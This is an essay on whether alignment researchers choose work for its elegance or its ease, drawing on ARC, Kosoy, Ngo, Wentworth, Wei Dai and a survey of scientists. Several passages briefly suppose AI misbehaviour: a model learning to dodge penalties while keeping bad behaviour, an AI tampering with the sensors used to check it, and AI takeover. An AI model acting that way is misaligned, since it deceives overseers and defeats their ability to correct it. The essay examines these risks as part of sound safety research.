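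But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. If they were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time. In fact both are odd half the time, so we should double the estimate. We also need to correct for divisibility by 3. Under independence, the probability that neither number is divisible by 3 would be (2/3)², or 4/9. The actual proportion is 1/3, so we multiply by (1/3)/(4/9), which is 3/4. Each larger prime requires a similar but smaller correction.

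| What the argument takes into account | Estimated number of pairs |
|---|---|
| How common primes are | 6,162 |
| Division by 2 | 12,324 |
| Division by 3 as well | 9,243 |
| Division by 5 as well | 8,665 |
| Division by 7 as well | 8,424 |
| Division by every prime | 8,136 |

The true number is 8,169. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores that primes become rarer as numbers get larger. None of this proves anything, and the second estimate is worse than the first. But each correction has an explicit reason, and the answer stabilizes as more corrections are added.

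An invented example shows why this could matter for AI safety. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If we presume the conditions are independent, we would expect the dangerous behaviour once in a trillion inputs. Suppose we then notice that both conditions depend on the same earlier part of the network, so when one holds, the other does too half the time. The estimate rises to one in two million. A million random tests would have a 61 per cent chance of finding nothing, but a system that handled a billion requests a day would misbehave about 500 times a day.

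In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs, as *Competing with sampling* explains. The bet behind this goal is the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* describes it as the idea that a method that exploits the structure of a computation should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an early success. For wide MLPs (simple layered networks) with random weights, ARC could estimate the average output without running the network once, and its estimates were more accurate than sampling both in theory and in practice. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

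However, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, and safety depends on what a network learns. ARC still needs tools that identify structure as training adds it to the weights, and a way to handle real inputs, such as messages to ChatGPT, which no formula describes. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time staff work on the agenda.

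ARC's plan, as Christiano describes it in *Returning to ARC*, needs every computational phenomenon to have a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have almost always eventually managed to explain surprising results from simulations. The plan also needs explanations to be not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, and Christiano gives this less than even odds. Overall, Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent, and that very few other projects offer as much.

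### The objection from deep learning's history

In a 2023 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner described ARC's work as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs". Aschenbrenner respected Christiano but pointed out that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition, and expected the same of alignment. But the essay also praises researchers who use conceptual arguments to pick methods that might work on superhuman systems and then test those methods on current models.

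*Returning to ARC* contains an answer, though Christiano wrote it as a general case for the agenda. Christiano agrees that experiments matter and now believes that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding of the systems we have. But Christiano sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. Those methods might well fail together. If a developer penalises bad behaviour, a model may learn to avoid the penalty and keep the behaviour, and a more capable model would do this better. Christiano therefore wants people to start now on a backup that relies on different assumptions, because they would have only months or years once the other methods failed.

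I think this reply mostly works.

Experimentation worked well in deep learning because engineers could immediately see whether a change had improved performance. That feedback becomes unreliable if a model behaves well only to avoid a penalty, and Aschenbrenner too expected that humans would be unable to supervise superhuman systems reliably. The complaint about proofs is also out of date, because ARC now checks its estimates against sampling and hopes that gradient descent, the automatic search that trains networks, will one day find the explanations too. Still, the history of deep learning is a good reason to expect theories of neural networks to fail, and anyone who forecasts 10 per cent largely accepts that.

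### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

These agendas reflect a more general disagreement about whether intelligence has a compact theory. In a 2018 essay, Richard Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole body, the genes and the surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". He doubted it because human and animal intelligence is very messy, and so are neural networks, the nearest copy anyone has made.

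Kosoy disagreed, starting with the example of fitness, which is roughly the expected number of an organism's descendants. Biologists routinely study fitness with mathematical models, and those models are useful even though individual organisms are complicated.

Kosoy's main argument comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. We expect a fairly simple physics of planets, which would tell us what shapes continents can have and which are likely. We don't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all the continents on all planets. A human brain is like Africa in that it is full of accidents, in its case of biology and history. A theory of intelligence would be about the set of all possible minds, and specifying that set takes far fewer words than specifying any one mind in it. Kosoy adds that rationality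 is in a sense more fundamental than physics, since it consists of the rules people use to find the right physics. If physics is simple, the rules for discovering it ought to be simple too.

A commenter answered that "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better", and gave matrix multiplication as an example. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a more complicated method that takes about n^2.8 steps. It cuts the tables into quarters and uses seven smaller multiplications instead of eight, but many more additions. Methods that bring the exponent down to about 2.4 are much more complicated still. Perhaps good algorithms for intelligence are like this, and the best ones are too complicated for anybody to understand.

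Kosoy considered two ways this could turn out. A fairly simple algorithm might reach the best exponent, or come as close to it as one likes. Or the algorithms might become more complicated without limit as they improve, until better ones are prohibitively hard to find. Kosoy expects mathematicians to be able to prove which is the case, and the proof would be a theory of the subject. A theory of intelligence should likewise define intelligence and predict how it depends on an algorithm's length and running time, even if no good algorithm is short.

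The commenter then raised a harder problem, that machine learning can produce an algorithm that performs well but is too long for anyone to prove much about it. Kosoy replied that learning theorists do prove guarantees for learned algorithms, and that deep learning is still mysterious because the field is young, much as people built engines before they had thermodynamics. The commenter still thought it may be impossible to prove anything about some complex things.

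Kosoy's argument makes it fairly plausible that a compact theory of intelligence in general exists, but gives weaker support for the theory being of much use. The rules of chess fit on a page, and Shannon's description of ideal play is shorter still, yet nobody has a compact theory that picks good moves. Nor is the physics of planets enough to sail a ship around Africa without a chart. One commenter suggested a possible answer to this problem. Engineers built flying machines that are simpler and more reliable than birds without knowing most of the enormously complicated story of how birds fly. The same approach would help if people designed AI systems from a theory. At present companies grow them by training, so the theory would have to apply to systems that are more like birds than flying machines.

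### Why some do the work anyway

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, thought Ngo's essay had missed the point, and wrote that becoming a firm sceptic about realism would hardly change their own view of how important the research was. A critic then listed three things that Demski and MIRI seemed to believe: that people can learn more about ideal agents, that this will help them build AI systems they understand better, and that it will happen in time to matter. Demski agreed with the first claim, agreed somewhat with the second, and did not agree with the third. Demski's position was closest to the view that today's way of building AI looks so unpromising that there may be no better route than this research.

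Another researcher went further and denied that there is a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world". This researcher works on agent foundations because people are still confused about what words such as "agency" and "intelligence" describe, and sees little hope for AI safety while they remain so confused. *Meta-theory of rationality* asks when a theory of rationality helps people build agents, describe them, or become better agents themselves, which are uses that the debate tends to treat as one. Clearer concepts might help with one of these uses even if they don't amount to a compact theory.

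These replies weaken the charge of distortion, since somebody who does the work without expecting an elegant theory can't be doing it because they take elegance as evidence of truth. But the replies also make the agenda harder to evaluate. Researchers would recognise a compact theory if they found one, whereas people can feel less confused without having learned anything, as the previous section explained.

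### Ngo's change of mind

By 2026 Ngo was working on agent foundations and defending it against much the same doubts. A commenter on Ngo's retrospective of the field wrote that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any theory would have to rest on absurd simplifying assumptions. The commenter wrote that even studying human intelligence more closely seemed more relevant.

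Ngo asked whether people before Newton would have thought physics was too complicated for anything as simple as F = ma, and asked the same about life before Darwin, mathematical thought before Turing, and rational choice before the theory of expected utility. Ngo thinks the greatest theories are so elegant that hardly anyone beforehand could imagine the world being described so simply. A messy subject is therefore very hard to distinguish from one that people don't yet understand, and in many fields, though not all, assuming that the mess was real was a terrible bet.

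In 2018 Ngo used fitness as an example of a concept that resists compact theory, and in 2026 he used evolution as an example of a compact theory that nobody saw coming. Both descriptions are accurate. Natural selection explains in a sentence why living things look designed, but it doesn't let anyone calculate the fitness of a particular beetle. A theory of intelligence might have the same strengths and limits, in which case both of Ngo's comparisons would hold.

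Ngo's list contains only successes, so it has the selection effect described in the previous section, but the point about mess still holds. If a subject looks messy until a theory is found, whether or not there is one to find, then intelligence looking messy today is little evidence either way. This removes an argument against compact theory but doesn't provide one in its favour.

Other commenters had the impression that not much has come of agent foundations. One defence is that only MIRI and a few academics have tried, while enormous effort has gone into improving deep learning. Suppose, for illustration, that there are even odds that a compact theory exists, and that if it does, a decade of work on the present scale has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A decade without success then lowers the probability that the theory exists only from 50 to about 47 per cent, so the poor results so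 far are weak evidence against it. But on the same assumptions, another decade of similar work would have less than a 5 per cent chance of success. Anyone who makes this defence therefore has to accept low odds for further small efforts or argue for a much larger one.

The commenters also disagreed about whether theory can come first. One wrote that the steam engine preceded thermodynamics by more than a century, and that early engines gave scientists something to measure. Another corrected this history, noting that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat, and Thomas Savery's earlier one on Denis Papin's research. But the second commenter conceded that Black and Papin were closer to experimenters than to people who work with symbols.

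Another worry is that a good theory of intelligence would help companies build more powerful AI before it helped anyone align it. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that most useful alignment research will have this effect. Ngo believes that conceptual work favours alignment more than other research does, but he described this as an intuition and acknowledged that there was a gap to bridge. Supporters of compact theory need to answer this worry, since a true and elegant theory could still make matters worse.

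### What would favour each side

ARC has the clearest test. If its methods beat sampling on trained networks, and in particular warn of rare behaviour that testers then confirm, that would be strong evidence that compact principles apply to real AI systems. If every new network needs many corrections of its own, and the resources needed to explain a network grow much faster than those needed to train it, the sceptics will look right about the systems that matter. Few theoretical agendas give any timeline, but Christiano's *Returning to ARC* says that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

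The most persuasive result for Kosoy's agenda would be a learning algorithm that has a proven guarantee and competes with deep learning on ordinary tasks. A guarantee about existing networks would be equally persuasive if engineers learned something new from it. The agenda would look much worse if the theorems kept needing assumptions that no useful system satisfies, or if researchers proved that algorithms with such guarantees must be too slow to be practical.

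Agent foundations is harder to test, because its researchers are still looking for the right definitions. There is a precedent in computability theory, where Alonzo Church, Turing and others defined computation in quite different ways. Their definitions turned out to be equivalent, which persuaded people that they had found something real. If independent definitions of agency converged similarly, that would favour Ngo's present view, especially if the shared definition then predicted something surprising about trained models. The view Ngo held in 2018 would be favoured if researchers kept producing definitions that didn't agree, each suited to its own toy problem.

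Further progress in deep learning by trial and error would be little evidence for or against a compact theory, since Kosoy and Christiano both expect it. But AI may allow the formal agendas to be tested sooner. Christiano reports that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to lead that effort. If proofs and calculations have been the bottleneck, the formal agendas should soon produce far more than they have so far. If they don't, the more likely explanation is that they lack the right concepts, or that there is no compact theory to find.

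## The case that the pull is towards tractable and prestigious work

Only a handful of people work on the theories described above, even though these are the most elegant agendas in alignment research. Anyone who thinks that a taste for elegance distorts the field has to explain this. John Wentworth, who prefers approaches modelled on physics, thinks that most of the field instead picks problems because they are easy. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he takes this as given, refers doubters to earlier essays, and tries to explain how so many capable people came to choose problems this way.

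### Selection, flinching and recruitment

Wentworth's main explanation works even if nobody has bad motives. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on alignment. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. Bob works on debate. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him because they can see those results, even though nobody can easily measure whether he has made humanity safer.

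Suppose 100 people enter the field every year and half of them choose hard problems. Each year 80 per cent of the people working on easy problems stay, but only 20 per cent of those working on hard ones do. The numbers settle at 250 people on easy problems and about 63 on hard ones, so four fifths of the field does easy work even though newcomers had no preference for it. This result doesn't depend on the value of the work, and Wentworth acknowledges that, under his model, the easy problems could be the right ones. Because differences in retention can produce this imbalance, the make-up of a field is also poor evidence of its members' taste.

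Companies can filter ideas in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while another has a view that could loosely be read as permitting it. The executive adopts the second adviser's view, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than anything that adviser believed.

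Selection doesn't explain why newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has rewarded them. Wentworth explains this drift through the example of Carol, who is also studying latent knowledge and notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. This could hide failures completely, so researchers couldn't fix them by trial and error. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this flinching, and thinks the justifications come afterwards. Carol may say that solving an easier version is still useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder version. Most often, she never asks whether her work helps, because everyone around her acts as though it does.

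The evidence for flinching is mostly Wentworth's impressions of other researchers. He also mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt. Participants apparently often made a simplifying assumption and then claimed the level was impossible without it. But Wentworth says someone who flinches will always find another justification. If so, nothing researchers say to defend their choice of problem can count against the charge, which makes it very hard to test.

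Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people who can see a way to tackle the hard problems. He thinks this takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. Many newcomers have come through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he describes them as fairly standard science and engineering undergraduates. He would keep the people he wants to recruit mostly separate from the existing field, in a community like the one that gathered at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

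Wentworth's remedy could introduce a bias of its own. He wants physicists for their skills, but they would also bring their taste, which Hossenfelder criticizes. Crick warned about what happens when physicists apply that taste to messier subjects.

### Marginal impact and missing credit

Richard Ngo describes a similar shift in his 2026 retrospective. He writes that early alignment researchers looked for new scientific concepts, while most of their successors try to improve existing systems step by step. A senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him that the best way to track the company's progress was to use Claude, its AI model, and see how aligned it was.

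Ngo attributes much of this to people justifying research by its marginal impact, or how much better they expect the future to be if they do the work than if they don't. Nobody can observe the future in which they did something else, so a person who wants a certain job can usually think of some scenario in which taking it helps. Ngo compares this to an investor who knows the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts.

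Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano and others worked on it as a step towards scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly. In *What just happened?* Ngo says he knows of only two attempts at more principled scalable oversight research at OpenAI, and that neither went very far. Meanwhile, human feedback helped companies turn language models into popular chatbots. Ngo also says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. This is useful first-hand evidence of motive, though he now works on agent foundations and acknowledges that readers may think he is promoting his own field.

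Marginal reasoning also leaves little room for curiosity. Ngo thinks researchers learn very little by asking only whether a method works. He prefers the example of Darwin, who was fascinated by birds and beetles that other people would have found mundane. Darwin could hardly have justified studying them by the expected impact.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, added in reply to Ngo that people get almost no credit for steps they didn't take. In early 2023 the group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts and building software around them to help them act as agents. The members published none of this and went back to studying how agents can be made up of other agents. If ACS had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead it had trouble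 keeping people and getting funding, although Kulveit later said that this was mainly true from 2023 to 2025 and that its funding has since increased.

Kulveit doubts that most people can resist such incentives for long. Their beliefs usually shift until the rewarded work seems harmless or even helpful, and they rarely decide to do harm for money. Clever people go through the same shift, but with more sophisticated justifications.

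Ngo answered that communities that do give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run. But another commenter pointed out that anyone can claim to have held back. Someone suggested that researchers publish a coded fingerprint of each withheld idea and reveal the idea once others have found it. A researcher who had considered this replied that proving the idea had been any good would take too much work.

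### Problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that popular safety work might even do harm. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while it remains unsolved. They may allow the release despite illegible problems, which are obscure or hard to understand. Dai argues that solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones.

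Suppose a company won't release a powerful system until it has solved a legible problem, which will take six years. An illegible problem will take eight. If extra researchers help the company finish the legible problem in four years, it releases the system with the illegible one only half solved. If they instead persuade the company that the illegible problem is serious, it waits eight years and both are solved. This is why Dai thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) includes the problem of how competently AI systems can reason about philosophy, which Dai considers still largely illegible and therefore neglected.

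All this assumes that leaders would delay releasing systems with obvious faults. A commenter doubted it, because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release such systems anyway, fixing the faults doesn't bring release forward, and it prevents some harm. The commenter also suggested that legible problems might tend to be the important ones, in which case Dai would be directing scarce researchers to fruitless work.

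According to Dai's summary, Christiano defends work on human feedback by arguing that researchers may need to solve a legible problem before they can solve a less legible one. Aligning current models could teach them what they need to know to align more capable ones. Dai would ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to aim for.

Legible problems aren't always easy to solve. Any executive can understand why users shouldn't be able to get around a chatbot's safeguards, yet stopping them has been hard. The problem would attract researchers who wanted to please executives but might put off those who wanted quick results.

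### Replies to the charge

Leo Gao agreed with Wentworth that most prosaic alignment work is basically streetlighting, but thought it a mistake to conclude that the whole field had gone astray, because progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like direct work on its central difficulty. Gao compares alignment with the development of AI itself. Some language researchers used to insist that neural networks only matched patterns without grasping meaning, so building bigger ones was no progress towards real intelligence. They were partly right about the networks' faults but wrong about the progress. Gao estimates that at least 90 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are useless for building general AI, yet the field has advanced alarmingly fast.

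Wentworth replied that he was less worried about the amount of bad work than about the bad work being the most popular. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in machine learning too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Hardly anyone noticed OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, when it came out.

Gao then gave interpretability as an example of work that might turn out to matter. Wentworth largely agreed, saying that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seems to be. This narrows his criticism considerably, but he dismissed most of Gao's other examples, including scalable oversight, as basically useless for aligning AI systems much smarter than people.

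A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of the alleged streetlighting is sensible attention to tractability. Suppose solving a hard problem is worth 100 units and a year's work has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, while solving an easier problem is worth 5 units and has a 30 per cent chance. The expected values are 0.5 and 1.5, so the easier problem is the better choice. If solving it is worth only 1 unit, its expected value drops to 0.3 and the hard problem is better. The choice depends on how much the easier work is worth, which Wentworth takes as given.

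The same reviewer said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of researchers in MATS, an alignment training programme. The reviewer also thought that about 80 per cent of the essay was a complaint that the average alignment researcher's taste differs from Wentworth's. This second criticism may be unfair to the selection model, which does not depend on anyone's taste, but it is a reasonable objection to the hiring advice.

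Some people said Wentworth's description didn't fit their colleagues. One commenter wrote that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the big problem, and that about 90 per cent were doing work that looked good by that standard. They added that researchers gain socially by pointing out new difficulties such as sensor tampering, which should discourage flinching. Another commenter, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing tractable or comfortable things. Both could be right, because the first commenter was mainly describing people at established organisations and allowed that academia and training programmes might be very different, while Alice, Bob and Carol are all newcomers.

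Ngo criticised Christiano for working on human feedback when the real aim was something like debate. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team rejected Ngo's idea of good science, and thinks that skipping simple methods almost always backfires. If a model starts giving better answers after being trained through debate, the whole improvement might come from the human judgements that debate also uses, and researchers can't find out without trying ordinary human feedback. The team leader also thinks that Ngo overrates people's ability to recognise progress through argument alone. Practical applications help show which insights are real, and without them, researchers may fall for intellectual fads.

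Ngo replied that he didn't want to put any question off limits. He praised experiments on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples, because researchers did them largely out of curiosity. So he does not object to experiments as such. But he also thinks other scientists often take decades to recognise a breakthrough, and if so, a funder has little hope of telling one from a fad in time. The team leader's argument about simple methods is stronger, at least on whether a more complicated method adds anything.

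Neither of them showed whether the field had gained or lost overall. The team leader said they would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and would have good reason to change course if those choices had made things worse. But finding out would require carefully estimating both the benefits of alignment work and how much it sped up AI development. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals. The team leader did concede that the effects of acting are easier to see than the effects of holding back, so assessments made in hindsight favour people who acted. This supports Kulveit's complaint about credit.

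Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by Wentworth's praise for the conference but didn't want it drawn into an "alignment culture war". He thinks mathematical research on alignment is neglected and could be crucial, but he also finds sparse autoencoders exciting and considers research on debate vitally important. He accepts that theory may arrive too late or fail while prosaic ideas succeed. He quoted Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of the mainstream approach but warned that people can easily trick themselves with "philosophically beautiful ideas". Another commenter agreed that prosaic research is valuable but argued that an additional researcher would now contribute more by working on theory, because so few people do. This argument supports the kind of work Ngo wants, though it relies on reasoning about marginal impact, which he distrusts.

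### Telling ease from elegance

The anonymous critic of agent foundations accused theorists of streetlighting too, and Wentworth's selection model fits them quite well. Like Bob, someone who proves a theorem about a toy model every year has tangible results that others can check, whether or not the theorem is relevant to real AI systems. Ngo's examples of streetlighting in machine learning also come from theory. He writes that until recently almost all reinforcement learning theorists studied unrealistically simple settings, in which an agent can keep a table with an entry for every situation, because it was easier to prove things about them.

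In such cases a taste for elegance and a preference for easy work lead to the same choice. To tell them apart, we need cases where they conflict. The funder's scoring formula from the first section can include both:

score = V + λE + μT

As before, V is the estimated value of the work and E is its elegance. T measures how soon the work will produce results that others can check. Critics of elegance think λ is too high, whereas Wentworth thinks μ is too high. The table gives invented values for three projects with the same V.

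| Project | E | T | Bonus if λ = 1 and μ = 0 | Bonus if λ = 0 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems about a toy model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A general theory of agency | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A test for one kind of bad behaviour | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The popularity of toy theorems therefore doesn't show whether researchers are drawn to elegance or to tractable and prestigious work. Comparing support for the general theory with support for the behavioural test would be more informative. If funders and researchers think the two are equally valuable but favour the theory, elegance is probably influencing them. If they favour the test, they probably want quick results, although they may also care about prestige. Investigators would need to compare projects at institutions of similar standing, and ask people to estimate each project's value before they know how it fared.

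People's reasons for leaving could also help. Alice gives up when she gets no results, whereas someone who loves a theory may keep going without any. Altair has stayed with agent foundations for more than three years without a finished theory, but this doesn't prove an aesthetic attachment, because someone who soberly believed the work needs ten years would also stay. Asking people beforehand what would make them stop, and then checking whether they stop when it happens, would be better evidence.

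AI could also provide a natural experiment. As models prove more of the theorems, formal results become quicker to produce, but the underlying theories don't become more elegant. If people then move into formal work, the shortage of quick results probably helped keep them away before. Investigators would still have to account for the fact that faster proofs let researchers achieve more with the same effort, so some people would move even if they cared only about the work's value.

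## Do researchers choose their work by its beauty?

Most claims about what attracts alignment researchers come from people describing their colleagues. It would be more direct to ask researchers what drew them to their work and whether they think beauty is a sign of truth. Nobody seems to have done this across the alignment field, but Brandon Vaidyanathan, a sociologist at the Catholic University of America, has asked thousands of physicists and biologists such questions.

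### A survey of physicists and biologists

Vaidyanathan had earlier helped interview scientists about religion. Several said they had given up better-paid careers and accepted long hours and harm to their family lives because the work was beautiful. He had thought only Nobel Prize winners talked this way, so he set up a study to find out how common it was.

*Beauty is truth* (Spencer, 2022) describes a 2021 survey in which a research firm approached 22,840 scientists at 233 universities and research institutes in India, Italy, the UK and the US. Of these, 3,442 completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 15.2 per cent, and the team interviewed 215 scientists at length. The team called the project "Work and Well-Being in Science" so that it wouldn't attract mainly people who cared about beauty. That was sensible, but the scientists who responded may have been unusually happy or unhappy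 in their work.

The team sorts scientists' answers into three kinds of beauty, which Vaidyanathan's *Beauty in Science* calls sensory beauty, useful beauty and the beauty of understanding. Sensory beauty is the beauty of things scientists look at, such as cells and stars, and 75 per cent of respondents find beauty in what they study. Useful beauty is beauty that scientists treat as a guide, for example when they prefer a theory because it is simple or symmetrical. The beauty of understanding is what people feel when they grasp the order or mechanism behind something. Ritz and Vaidyanathan's later article, *Aha = wow*, reports that nearly 95 per cent of the scientists have felt it at some point.

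Sensory beauty does affect which field some researchers choose. One Italian biologist left computer science for biology after seeing cells under a microscope. Beauty drew this researcher from a formal subject to a messy one, which is the opposite of what critics of alignment theory worry about. Spencer reports that physicists more often associated beauty with symmetry and simplicity, and biologists with complexity, although both groups valued elegance and hidden order.

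Far fewer scientists think beauty is a sign of truth. The survey asked whether beautiful mathematics is a guide to truth and whether elegant theories are more likely to be correct than inelegant ones.

| Statement | Physicists | Physicists and biologists together |
|---|---|---|
| Beautiful mathematics is a guide to truth | 35% agree, 34% disagree | 27% agree, 34% disagree |
| Elegant theories are more likely to be correct | 23% agree, 42% disagree | 23% agree, 39% disagree |

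The two columns come from separate articles and describe different groups, so their figures do not conflict. The articles do conflict on a third question, whether beauty in an equation matters more than agreement with experiment, as the physicist Paul Dirac once wrote. Ritz and Vaidyanathan report that 77 per cent of physicists disagree with Dirac and 8 per cent agree, but Vaidyanathan's own article gives 70 and 9 per cent, also for physicists. The second pair may include biologists too, like the other percentages in that article, but this is a guess. In either case, at least seven physicists in ten reject Dirac's view and fewer than one in ten accept it.

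Vaidyanathan says that physicists were more likely than biologists to agree with both statements in the table. The difference is clear for beautiful mathematics. If physicists made up half the sample, only about 19 per cent of biologists agreed. But 23 per cent of physicists agreed with the statement on elegant theories, the same as in the whole sample, so the two disciplines can hardly have differed on it. Physicists were also slightly more likely than the whole sample to disagree with it. This matters for the argument about alignment, because critics of alignment research complain about elegance, and physicists are supposed to be the scientists with the strongest taste for it.

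Around a third of physicists neither agreed nor disagreed with each statement. In *A Beautiful Quest*, a notice from CFCUL, a centre for the philosophy of science in Lisbon, the team says that most scientists regard beauty as provisionally useful, but as neither a reliable guide to truth nor a liability. Spencer's executive summary is more favourable, saying that beauty serves as both an indicator of truth and a motivator. The survey figures fit the notice's description better.

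So beauty draws many scientists in, but few say they treat it as evidence. The survey questions were about theories in general, though, and a physicist who rejects elegance as a principle may still give an elegant theory more time. Hossenfelder's complaint is about what physicists do, and those who had absorbed a taste in the way McAllister describes might not notice they were using it. The survey also had no question about whether elegance is a good reason to start working on a theory, which is closer to the choice alignment researchers and their funders face.

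Some scientists also gave reasons for valuing elegance that have little to do with taste. An American biologist told the team that an elegant experiment reaches its answer directly and has fewer things to control for, which makes the result more convincing. A short theory might have a similar advantage if its brevity made mistakes easier to find.

### Beauty as a reason to stay

Paulo, a stem cell biologist in the US, fell in love with neurons while photographing them as an undergraduate. He told Ritz and Vaidyanathan that his field also has a beauty that isn't visual. He struggled to describe it, then called it an appreciation of how complex things are and the realisation that "We can know it all." This is close to the ambition of fully understanding a neural network. It doesn't depend on brevity, because someone can find a long, untidy explanation beautiful for leaving nothing out.

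Paulo later had so many grant applications rejected that the stress put him in hospital, and he prepared to look for another job. A mentor persuaded him that grants weren't the most important thing, and reminded him how keen his students were on science. He stayed and eventually got his funding. Ritz and Vaidyanathan think beauty helped him persevere, although the mentor also helped.

The survey offers some support for a general link. Scientists who more often experienced beauty, awe or wonder at work scored higher on a measure of flourishing that included health, friendships and a sense of meaning. The association held after the team controlled for burnout, pressure to publish and mistreatment. But everyone answered only once, so we can't tell whether these experiences make scientists flourish or flourishing makes scientists more open to beauty. The measure of beauty, awe and wonder also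 combined elegance with other pleasures. On average, scientists took pleasure in the elegance of an equation, model or experiment slightly more often than a few times a year, whereas they felt grateful for learning something new almost a few times a month.

If beauty helps people stay, it could change who works in a field even if nobody chose a problem for its beauty. In the previous section's invented example, 50 newcomers a year took up hard problems and only 20 per cent of the people working on them stayed each year, so their number settled at about 63. If 10 of the 50 newcomers loved the subject so much that 80 per cent of such people stayed each year, while the other 40 left at the old rate, the numbers would settle at 50 people who love the subject and 50 who don't. People who love the subject would then be half of those working on hard problems, though only a fifth of the newcomers.

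People join such a field for the same mixture of reasons as everyone else, but those who don't enjoy the work leave. A visitor would therefore meet many enthusiasts and might wrongly conclude that people had joined for pleasure. Having many enthusiasts might even be useful, because without them fewer people would work on the hard problems. It becomes harmful if they also decide what the whole field should work on and mistake their enjoyment for a sign that the work is valuable.

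### What equations do to readers

Taste could also affect research through the people who judge it. Two 2012 studies tested how readers respond to mathematics, and their results at first appear to conflict.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Kimmo Eriksson, a Swedish mathematician who had moved into social science, recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees. He gave each of them the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence about a mathematical model, with an equation, to one of the two abstracts. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and made no sense there. Participants then rated the quality of the research.

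The abstract with the meaningless equation got the higher rating from 62 per cent of the 84 participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and from 46 per cent of the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. If the equation had made no difference, we would expect about 50 per cent in each group. The margin of error for groups of this size is 10 to 12 percentage points, so the equation had a modest effect on the humanities and social science group and no detectable effect on the other. The difference between the two groups is borderline statistically significant.

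Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson, biologists at the University of Bristol, counted the equations in 649 papers on ecology and evolution that three leading journals published in 1998, and looked up how often other scientists had cited each paper. Each additional equation per page of the main text was associated with 28 per cent fewer citations overall and 35 per cent fewer from non-theoretical papers. Other theorists tended to cite long papers full of equations more often, but there weren't enough theorists to make up the difference.

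The comparison was observational, so the papers with many equations may also have been about narrower subjects, which could explain their lower citations. Equations in an appendix weren't associated with fewer citations, which suggests that equations in the main text put readers off, since a biologist could skip the appendix and still use the result. This isn't conclusive either, because authors who move their equations to an appendix may also write more clearly.

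The two studies are compatible because their readers had different tasks. Eriksson's participants only had to give an opinion of an abstract, and an equation they couldn't assess made the work look more serious. Fawcett and Higginson's biologists had to understand a paper well enough to build on it, and equations made that harder. Mathematics can therefore raise the standing of research among people who only have to judge it, while reducing its use among people who might apply it.

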